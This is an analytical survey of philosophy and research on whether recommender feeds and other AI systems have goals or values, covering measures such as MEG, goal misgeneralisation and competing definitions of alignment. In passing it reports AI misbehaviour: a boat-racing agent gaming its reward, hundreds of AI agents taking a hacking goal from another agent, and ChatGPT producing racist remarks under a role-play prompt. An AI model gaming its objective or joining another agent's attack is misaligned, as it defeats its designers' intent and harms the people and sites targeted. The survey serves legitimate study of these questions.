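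Others regard all such talk as metaphor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system really is, so behaviour that invites a description in terms of goals should not be taken as evidence that the system has them. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses "want" of AI systems in what it calls a purely behaviourist sense, meaning only that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, not that they would mind failing. On the metaphor view, none of the three test systems has a goal, and only the people who built or run them do.

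*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls treating talk of an AI's goals as metaphor "an old reflex", and replies that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. It also cites the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took their goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from any human. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that for anyone who accepts Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is good evidence that it is one, though a defender of the metaphor view can reject the criterion.

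These replies are strongest for systems that plan over many steps and can take instructions, and a ranker does neither. Someone who says "the feed wants you to keep watching" could say "YouTube sorts videos by predicted watch time" without losing any meaning. The second version also makes it clearer who made the decision. So the metaphor view seems about right for thermostats and supervised rankers. It is less satisfying for a recommender that has learned to give up watch time now to get more later, because an accurate explanation of its choices has to mention their consequences.

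### Goals that come from training

That sensitivity to later results is central to *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022). The paper starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to let an internal state control its behaviour because that state tracks something in the world. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system registers red pellets. Dretske counts this pecking as an action because the visual state came to control it by going with red pellets.

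Butlin objects that the theory covers too many systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures "panda" in response to certain internal patterns because those patterns occurred with pictures of pandas. It satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything. Its labels do not affect which picture comes next, and its training procedure compares each label only with the correct one for that picture.

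Butlin therefore adds a condition. A system has goals only if the learning process that produced its behaviour was sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning the contribution that an output makes to later success by changing what the system faces next. Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how this works. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

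error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose a recommender can open a session with a comic clip, which viewers watch for five minutes before leaving, or with a two-minute trailer, after which they watch a film for 20 minutes. A supervised ranker that predicts watch time for one video at a time would choose the clip. A Q-learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 might start with an estimate of 2 for the trailer. Once it has learned that the film is worth 20, the error for the trailer is 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 18, so it raises the estimate. Over many sessions, its estimate for the trailer approaches 20, while its estimate for the clip stays at 5. The learner then chooses the trailer because it leads to the film.

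Butlin compares training with natural selection. On a standard view in the philosophy of biology, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood caused hearts to persist. Training likewise preserves the features of a model that have the right effects, so they acquire functions and can malfunction. But the heart has no goals, and Butlin thinks a supervised classifier has none either. A goal arises only when the training process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and adjusts the system to earn more reward over a whole series of interactions. This is a thin notion of a goal, and it leaves open whether the system has anything like values.

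A thermostat has no goal on this account because it did not learn, and a supervised ranker has only a function. A reinforcement-learning recommender has a goal, and keeps it even if engineers freeze the model after training, because its choices still result from the right kind of history. A system that learns which of five thumbnails draws the most clicks also learns from rewards, but it generally has no goal because its task is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each choice does not affect the situations that follow.

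The boundary is harder to find in a real feed. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, in which a learner records the total reward that followed each action, averages the results, switches to the actions with higher averages, and repeats. A team could come very close to this by training a supervised model to forecast total watch time for the rest of the session, showing the items with the highest forecasts first, and retraining on the results. The training code for each round would still look like ordinary supervised learning. Applying Butlin's test therefore requires knowing how the company labels and refreshes its data, as well as which algorithm it uses.

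Butlin's account depends on a system's history, so it can also classify two systems differently even when they behave identically. Engineers could use supervised learning to copy every choice of a reinforcement learner. Butlin says the copy would not be an agent because its training, unlike the original's, was never sensitive to instrumental value. This is consistent, but it limits how much the account can help people who use a feed, because the copy would recommend the same videos and cause the same harm.

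*Discovering Agents* (2022) instead proposes that a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour on learning that its actions now had different consequences. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it carries on as before if someone alters the heater. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement-learning process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally is not, which is the opposite of Butlin's verdict.

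The test applies fairly well to feeds. A frozen ranker that sorts by forecast watch time will keep doing so even if watching starts to drive subscribers away, but the company that measures the result, retrains the ranker and changes its weights may well notice. On this view, most of the goal-directedness in YouTube's move from clicks to watch time belonged to the company and its feed together.

### Goals represented inside the model

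A stricter view holds that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws on psychological research that defines goals as cognitive representations of future possibilities, so that behaviour guided by a goal is proactive and not just reactive. The survey adapts this idea to machines by requiring an agent to have a compact representation of its goal and a way to assess its progress. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale for purpose whose lowest level is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive."

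Taken literally, the machine version of this test gives an odd result, because a thermostat meets both requirements. Its dial represents a target temperature, and its thermometer shows how far the room is from that target. The supervised ranker meets neither requirement, since it has a forecast for each video but no target and no measure of progress. A reinforcement-learning recommender has often learned only which choices tend to earn reward, and may not represent the reward as something to reach. Defenders of the representational view can exclude the thermostat by requiring a richer, properly cognitive kind of representation, but then they have to explain what that is. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes to clarify goal representations by working out their form and meaning separately.

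Finding a representation inside a trained model is also hard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's openly released language model, the narrow task of walking to a goal square in a grid. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers for reading information from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified each square's contents with roughly 70% accuracy. Even in the largest grids, it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average.

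The probes also helped explain the model's mistakes. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the researchers had decoded from the model. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an imprecise map of the grid, though some wrong moves would have fitted the decoded map by chance.

A probe can find information that a model does not use, so Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changed. Altering a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. They could shift the model's choices only by altering all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They therefore leave open whether the representations they found cause the behaviour.

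### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a numerical measure on Dennett's idea. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, an analyst first draws a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. In the paper's main example, a mouse senses whether cheese is to its left or right, moves one way, and either gets the cheese or misses it. The analyst marks the move as the decision and proposes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

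The analyst then works out how a mouse with that goal would behave. Assuming that it always succeeds would be too strict, because a clumsy mouse can still want cheese. So for each average level of utility that the mouse could reach, the analyst takes the most random behaviour that reaches it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the degree of success. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option d is then:

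P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

U(d) is the expected utility of option d, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β = 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is very high, it almost always makes the best choice.

Finally, the analyst finds the β that best predicts the real choices and subtracts the score of a random guess among n options:

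MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that actually occur. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity comes out in bits. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two items, that one always has higher utility by the same margin, and that the system picks it 90% of the time. The best β is the one that predicts exactly this 90%, so:

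MEG = 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 1 = 0.53 bits

A system that always picked the better item would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. A β that overstated the system's reliability as 99% would lower the score to 0.32 bits, because each mistake would be penalised heavily. The score also depends on the margins. If the margin were three times as large in half of the pairs, instead of equal in all of them, the same 90% record would give about 0.45 bits, since the formula assigns mistakes a lower probability when more is at stake.

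Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, and MEG is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. Less intuitively, a system that picks the *worse* item 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because MEG measures how unlikely such results would be by chance, in either direction. The maximum score also depends on the number of options. A ranker that picks one video from 1,000 could score up to about 10 bits, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for a choice between two.

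*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that learns by trial and error to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. If that is the only optimal policy, the thermostat's MEG score for the goal of keeping the room at 70°F is 1 bit per decision, the maximum for an on-off choice. A thermostat built with the same rule gets the same score, because MEG ignores a system's history, which Butlin's account depends on.

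Whether a recommender counts as having a goal depends on which goal the analyst tests. A supervised ranker should score well for watch time on the next video and less well for watch time over the whole session, while a recommender trained on sessions should show the reverse. Analysts can also search over many utility functions and report the best fit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this could help when people suspect a recommender of influencing users' preferences but do not know in what direction.

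Their experiments used a much simpler setting, CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from the top left to the top right without entering the cliff squares between them, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced a growing share of the agent's best moves with random ones. The score for the official reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.20 with 50%, and was close to zero with 90%. The score for the best-fitting utility function the algorithm found fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09 at the same three levels. Even at 10%, some other goal predicted the agent's behaviour far better than the reward the researchers had used to build it.

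The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured an agent that played perfectly each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the official reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the official reward roughly halves, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best-fitting goal keeps its high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it behaves just like an agent that cares only about those. (With a single square, the search does worse than the official reward because it may miss the best utility function.)

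These experiments all used small grids. Computing MEG requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment, so logs alone are not enough, and the calculation may become impractical for large systems. The operator of a feed could in principle compute MEG by experimenting on the feed, but an outsider could not.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with cases where MEG seems to give strange results. If the grid contains no cheese, moving at random is as good a way for the mouse to look for cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, moving at random is again as good as the best plan. An observer cannot tell the mouse's goal from its behaviour in either case.

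A deeper problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some protein or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one grid fits all of these. Similarly, an analyst could describe a feed as aiming at watch time, at watch time from people who see advertisements, or at long sessions on weekday evenings. A goal with one more condition added often fits the observed behaviour equally well.

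Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models one decision-maker in an environment that does not respond strategically. When two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Feeds also involve strategic responses, since video makers change the titles and lengths of their videos to suit the ranker, and engineers then change the ranker in response.

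Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a model does not settle whether it has goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose that a policy is goal-directed to the extent that it looks as if it came from optimising a sparse reward, one given in only a few situations. They fine-tuned versions of a language model with feedback on one random token in each sequence, on ten tokens, or on every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell these groups apart, even on a second set of mathematics problems. Rajcic and Søgaard question the step from sparse rewards to goals. The classifier detected how each model had been trained, which amounts to detecting goal-directedness only if one already accepts Xu and Rivera's definition.

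In their own test, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then used another classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can do the same job. The result shows that raw weights can be a poor place to look for goals, but it does not rule out other methods. Arghal and colleagues, for example, found information about the goal by probing a model's activity while it worked on a problem.

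The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that measurement is relative to a set of choices but not therefore arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame will agree on a car's speed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly claims that whether any system counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, such as where to draw its boundary and which variables could be the source of its actions. Once an analyst has fixed the boundary, the variables and the candidate goal, MEG has a definite value, and anyone who makes the same choices should get the same number.

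MacDermott and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. They acknowledge that, with a flexible enough choice of utility functions, any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, and that a low score may only mean that the analyst measured the wrong thing. They therefore present MEG as a measure of the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. On that reading, the zero scores in the missing-cheese and black-hole cases are correct, because behaviour there provides no evidence either way.

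The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that such measures can be useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. Researchers do have to give up the idea that there is a single fact about what a feed is "really" after. An auditor can still test whether watch time tonight or returning next month better predicts a feed's choices, as long as both tests use the same data and the same list of options. The problem of several parties adapting to each other is harder to answer, and it is a reason to doubt any confident score for a live feed.

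*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) avoids the metaphysical question and treats goal-directed behaviour as something engineers can increase or reduce. It defines intentionality as a profile of behaviour that shows purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and argues that this profile depends on design choices such as how long a system's memory lasts, how far ahead it plans and how freely it uses tools. A ranker that scores each video afresh would presumably rate low on most of these traits, while a recommender with a long memory that plans over whole sessions would rate higher.

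### Why a trained system may not pursue its training objective

Training preserves whatever worked on the training data, and more than one rule may have worked. Suppose a feed chooses between pairs of videos and has learned always to pick the longer one. In the data, the longer video also had more expected watch time in 90% of pairs, and the margin was the same each time. The feed therefore scores 0.53 bits for pursuing watch time, as in the earlier case of a 90% record, and a full bit for pursuing length. The engineers, who wanted watch time, see a system that is right nine times out of ten and may dismiss the errors as noise.

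Then the mix of videos changes. Some creators pad their videos to suit the ranker, others make short clips that people watch repeatedly, and soon the longer video has more expected watch time in only half of the pairs. The score for watch time drops to zero, while the score for length stays at one bit. The feed still follows the same rule, but that rule is no longer connected to the training objective. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG can identify a spurious goal as the true one because it measures only behaviour under existing conditions. They suggest that deliberately changing the conditions might distinguish the two.

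A system can also end up with a narrower goal than its objective without making any mistakes. The perfect agent in CliffWorld earned the same reward at any of four squares but consistently headed for the nearest ones. Similarly, a recommender rewarded equally for every hour watched may settle on whichever kind of video most reliably keeps people watching, such as gaming streams. Its results on the official metric would be excellent, so the operator would discover the narrowing only by looking at what it recommends.

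Habits from earlier training can also interfere. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some of their grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the language model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games. This matters for the feeds now built on language models, because these models bring associations that the operator did not choose and no one listed in the objective.

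Operators will rarely discover a substituted goal from logs of ordinary use, because it and the intended goal favour the same choice in most of the recorded cases. An operator who suspects that a feed has learned to favour length instead of watch time has to look for pairs in which the longer video is watched for less time, such as a padded 40-minute video that most people abandon after three minutes and a six-minute one that they watch to the end.

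## Whether a narrow system has values, and what aligning it can mean

People speak of a system's values in two senses. A system *has* a value if it can weigh considerations in light of it, as a doctor who values honesty can when deciding how much to tell a frightened patient. A feed that has learned to pick the longer video does not necessarily value length in this sense. A system *carries* a value if people built it so that using it tends to promote that value. A seat belt carries the value of safety, although it cannot weigh considerations.

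A ranker weighs things arithmetically, but that is far from having a value. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe compassion as a standing disposition, which depends on what an agent would do across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. X's formula gives a predicted reply the same weight whether the post announces a funeral or starts a quarrel. A person who valued conversation would treat those posts differently. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that Kantian moral theories require even more, because an agent has to understand what a reason is and test it before acting. He thought most artificial agents at the time were far from able to do this. The language models now used in some feeds can at least write out reasons for a decision, so the question is more open for them than for a formula that adds up likes and replies.

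An ordinary ranker, then, can be connected with values only by carrying them. Philosophers were debating whether any object can carry values long before feeds existed.

### Whether technology is neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that objects cannot carry values. His 2014 essay, titled after the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill", treats values as things that people hold and act on. Someone who inspects a bridge will find steel and concrete but no values. The bridge's history does not help either, because so many people with so many aims contributed to it that saying it embodies their values would tell us almost nothing.

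Pitt disputes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. As Gabriel and Ghazavi retell it, the planner Robert Moses built low bridges in New York that hindered public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. Historians have since disputed parts of the story. Pitt attributes any prejudice to Moses rather than to the bridges.

This view is useful for feeds because it keeps attention on the people who chose the weights. Its weakness is that a design can keep having its effect when nobody in charge shares the designer's values. A low bridge would still stop buses under a transport commissioner who hated segregation. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that any technology used at scale changes the balance of possible outcomes, making some more likely and excluding others. Pitt could accept this and still deny that technologies have values, since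 earthquakes also change which outcomes are likely and nobody thinks that earthquakes have values.

Ibo van de Poel, another philosopher of technology, adds design to the account by separating the value that designers intend from the value that people realise when they use the product. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he defines an *embodied* value as one that the designers intended and that proper use of the product realises. A seat belt that nobody fastens still embodies safety, even though it realises none. An earthquake embodies no value because nobody designed it.

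Van de Poel's definition has an awkward result for some engagement rankers. Suppose engineers try to avoid taking sides by giving every predicted action a weight of 1. A comic clip has a 12% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.14. A council notice about a road closure has a 1% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.02. Much the same will happen whenever a joke competes with a notice, so the feed consistently favours entertainment over local information. Under that definition, the feed embodies neither this preference, which no designer intended, nor even-handedness, which the designers intended but ordinary use does not produce.

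This seems too lenient to operators, who could avoid having unwelcome values attributed to their products by not looking into what the products do. *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* classes the approach van de Poel developed with Peter Kroes as an "intentional history" account and proposes one based on affordances instead. An affordance is something that an object makes possible or easy for a particular user. A low shelf, for example, makes it easy for a child to reach things. On this account, the ranker's slant towards jokes can count for or against it whatever its designers intended. But a feed has many affordances, from learning the guitar to insulting strangers, and somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

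Intentions can also become harder to separate from effects once a product is running. X's staff knew that the reply predictor was spreading posts that provoke anger, so leaving the ordinary reply weight unchanged was a decision. Foreseeing an effect is still different from intending it, as when a doctor prescribes a drug knowing it will cause nausea. But we normally hold people responsible for effects they foresaw and could have avoided, so the distinction matters less for blame than for deciding what values the ranker embodies.

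In the later *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel accepts that AI systems are more prone to unintended consequences than older systems because they learn and change. A value that engineers built into a feed at launch may be gone after several rounds of retraining. Embodied value is therefore a good guide to what a team tried to do and whether its design was sound, but the values that the feed realises are the ones that affect the people who use it or appear in it.

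### Six things to align a feed with

Engineers who want a feed to realise human values still have to decide what it should aim at. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets. The system could follow a person's instructions, or the intentions behind them. It could follow *revealed preferences*, which it infers from behaviour, or *ideal preferences*, which the person would have if they were rational and well informed. Or it could serve the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, or do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

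In practice, what a user asks for, hopes for and clicks on can easily differ. A viewer might open a video feed at eleven at night, before an early shift, and ask for football. They hope for highlights of the evening's match, but they also tend to click on clips of fans fighting, some of which humiliate a recognisable bystander.

| Target | What the feed would have to do | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
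| Instructions | Show anything about football, including a children's match from 2011 | The viewer meant tonight's match |
| Expressed intentions | Show the highlights | The viewer clicks more on the fights |
| Revealed preferences | Show the fights for as long as the viewer keeps clicking | The viewer will regret it in the morning |
| Ideal preferences | Show the highlights, then stop | Someone has to guess what a better-informed viewer would choose |
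| Interests | Encourage sleep, even if the viewer would knowingly choose to stay up | It overrides a considered choice |
| Values | Leave out the clips that humiliate the bystander, even if the viewer loves them | Someone has to choose the moral standard |

Engagement rankers mostly aim at revealed preferences, which operators can collect easily and in bulk. Gabriel's objections to this target are partly technical. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Someone who lets a video of a fight play to the end may enjoy violence, may be a police officer studying crowds, or may have put the phone down. Any behaviour is even consistent with a person being indifferent between all outcomes. Behaviour is also poor evidence of what people prefer in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies,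 where a bad recommendation could matter most.

Gabriel's other objections would remain even if the inference were perfect. People want things that harm them, and sometimes they want to harm or control others. He also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and ask for less than they deserve. A feed that satisfied such preferences exactly would still serve people badly.

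Ideal preferences are free of mistakes of fact and reasoning, but a fully informed person can still enjoy watching a stranger's humiliation. Interests are a better basis for alignment because people agree more that health, education and friendship are good for people than about which desires are rational. Gabriel points out that interests are still an incomplete basis, since stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible. They also leave open how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

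Gabriel therefore favours moral principles, which can combine several of the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would let the viewer watch whatever they liked unless it harmed somebody else. Since people disagree about morality, he thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, rather than to identify the true moral theory and put it into machines. This is persuasive as political philosophy, but it gives a team very little guidance on how to write a ranking formula.

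Gabriel mainly discusses one person with one AI system, whereas a feed follows an operator's instructions. It can follow them perfectly and still fail its viewers on all six counts.

### The operator's goals and everyone else's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, base their account on the difference between direct and social alignment. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They complain that well-known definitions blur the two. Russell, for instance, writes of objectives imperfectly aligned with "our own" without specifying whether "our" means the operator or all of humanity.

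Direct alignment can fail at three stages, because the operator has to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and get the system to act on it correctly. Korinek and Balwit imagine a man called Mark building a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, then being dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation. This is a direct failure at the first stage, because Mark's stated goal was narrower than what he wanted. In a second version, Mark learns about the polarisation and carries on, which makes the failure social. The code and its effects could be identical in both cases, so someone examining only the software could not tell which kind of misalignment it had.

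They attribute the gap between the two kinds of alignment to *externalities*, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Social alignment requires an operator only to weigh these effects as society would, not to eliminate them. For example, a feed that wins viewers from a rival imposes a large loss on the rival, but most societies permit such competition if it is legal and benefits consumers.

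It is harder to say what society wants when its members disagree. Suppose three versions of a feed would produce these levels of welfare for three groups of equal size.

| Version | Viewers | Video makers | People in the videos | Total | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would choose A, while someone who follows John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off would choose B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some plausible conditions, the only general way to combine individual rankings into a consistent social ranking is to let one person dictate the result. Korinek and Balwit conclude that complete social alignment cannot be achieved.

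Korinek and Balwit propose a more modest test. All three groups do worse under C than under A or B, so they can agree to reject C even though they cannot agree on A or B. Society's preferences then form a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and not others. A system is socially misaligned if it makes a choice that contradicts this ordering, as running C would. The test is workable, but it permits version A, which does very little for the people in the videos. Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to governance, including laws and rights that protect people whom a majority might overlook.

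### Whether a profitable feed is misaligned

If a feed earns what its company hoped for but leaves its viewers or the public worse off, some people would call it misaligned. Others would call it a well-aligned tool of a company whose interests differ from the public's.

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, judge a recommender by its users' values. They argue that popular recommenders pursue metrics that correlate only weakly with what users care about. To show what could be at stake, they estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million person-years a year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and they describe the whole analysis as very speculative.

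One reader replied that the algorithms "are already doing what the creators intended", and that the problem is therefore political. An engineer on Netflix's recommender doubted that there was a problem. The engineer argued that people would certainly rather have Netflix's recommendations than random ones, and that Netflix has a financial reason to pursue subscriptions rather than viewing. If people pay for what they want, the company's interests should match theirs. Viewers who say they want uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows might cancel if Netflix recommended the documentaries instead, and the engineer did not know how to interpret that. These are fair points about a subscription service, but they apply poorly to a feed funded by advertising, which viewers do not pay for, and to people who appear in a video without subscribing to anything.

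In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the evidence that recommenders cause harm was poor, though he was not convinced they were harmless either. The evidence consisted largely of news reports, and a study of phones and attention gave no reason to blame recommenders rather than, say, email. He also argued that without a clearly identified problem, nobody could know whether a given change would help. For example, a company might collect viewers' considered judgements from an unrepresentative sample and end up spoiling the feed for people who wanted mindless fun. In 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence for specific harms was weak and speculative.

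Shah's second doubt was about the concept of alignment. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, he explained alignment in terms of a particular class of failures, measured against what an AI's designers wanted. He regards deliberate action and planning in unfamiliar situations as central to the problem, and thinks recommenders lack both. Vendrov answered that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out long and novel sequences of actions. Shah replied that most such systems are better understood as repeating what has worked before. Whether recommenders plan depends on accounts of machine goals that philosophers dispute. Shah's argument gives researchers on advanced AI a reason to study something else, but a feed can harm someone without planning, so the people in the videos still have reason to complain.

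*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) also measures alignment against designers' wishes, but concludes that present systems are already misaligned. One of its two main cases is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for its score. The agent learned to go round in circles hitting targets, which scored more than finishing the race. The other case is ChatGPT, which in early 2023 could assert that 47 was larger than 64 and would produce racist remarks if a user asked it to pretend.

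Incompetence does not seem to explain how these systems behaved. Dung accepts that a chess program that tries to win and loses is incompetent, not misaligned. But finishing the boat race was easier than finding the exploit, and a weaker agent might have missed the exploit and raced as intended, so greater ability made the behaviour worse. Small changes to a prompt could also improve a language model's answers, which suggests that it already had the relevant ability.

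Dung mentions recommenders only in a footnote, as a possible case of misalignment, and his argument does not establish that feeds are misaligned. A feed would be misaligned if its designers intended it to make users happier and it learned to maximise clicks instead. If they wanted clicks all along, he questions whether it is misaligned at all. His reasoning still suggests a useful test, which is to compare a more accurate ranker with a cruder one. If the more accurate ranker leaves viewers less satisfied, as can happen when both predict clicks, lack of ability cannot be the explanation, and the objective is the more likely cause.

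Much of this disagreement is about what a company wanted, and companies usually want several things. YouTube adopted watch time both as a sign of happy viewers and as a source of revenue. The most practical evidence of what an operator wants is what it does after learning of a harm, particularly when the remedy costs money. An operator that gives up revenue to fix a feed probably had a direct alignment problem. One that studies the harm and leaves the feed unchanged has shown that the feed serves its goals well enough, so the conflict is between the operator and the people affected. The same feed can have both kinds of problem.

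Either case can reasonably be called "misaligned" as long as the speaker says with whom. The difference in remedies matters more. Better measurement can help an operator that has misjudged its own goals, but it may only make an indifferent operator more efficient. Dung expects misaligned systems to be less useful, which gives their makers a reason to improve them, as OpenAI had with ChatGPT's false answers. That incentive disappears when a feed is misaligned only with people outside the company that runs it, because the feed may be extremely useful to the company.

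### Whether preferences can stand for values

Even an operator with good intentions needs some way to represent what people value, and most choose preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists critics of this practice from 2018 onwards, including Gabriel, and notes that researchers typically describe even goal misgeneralisation as a mismatch between two utility functions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues including Gabriel and Vendrov, makes a broader case for replacing preferences altogether.

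They mainly object that a preference ordering can record anything that affects a choice, including addiction, fashion and pressure from other people. Someone who puts work before friends looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or afraid of their boss. The error then spreads through the institutions around a feed. A wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market, and by then nobody can recover what the user wanted.

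Preferences also leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the data show only opposite tastes, not the reasons each group could give the other, such as the search for truth or the dignity of people under attack. For the same reason, a model that contains only preferences can represent the rejection of slavery as a change in people's rankings, but not as progress. Some actions also make sense only as part of a shared practice. People applaud at a concert because that is how an audience shows appreciation, and a private reward for clapping explains this poorly.

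Edelman and colleagues think that the alternative of writing values down in ordinary language gives them too little structure. An AI system told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers. The instruction does not specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so it has to be interpreted again in each new case.

One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which set conditions on what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold, much as grammar constrains sentences without determining what people say. A model might require, for instance, that a value be part of living well and not merely a means to something else, which would exclude getting rich. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission that the person can recognise.

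Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive. A survey of preferences would instead ask which advice they favoured, and an open text box would attract slogans from both sides. If the same method were applied to a feed, the interviewer might ask what made a particular conversation worth having. Someone might answer that an old friend had admitted to something difficult, which a count of replies would not reveal.

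Defenders of preferences reply that economists already distinguish what people do from what they would endorse, and that some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. Others use "laundered" preferences, with biases removed, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want a cigarette. Edelman and colleagues answer that each of these corrections depends on a judgement from outside the theory. Somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and they cannot work that out from the preferences themselves.

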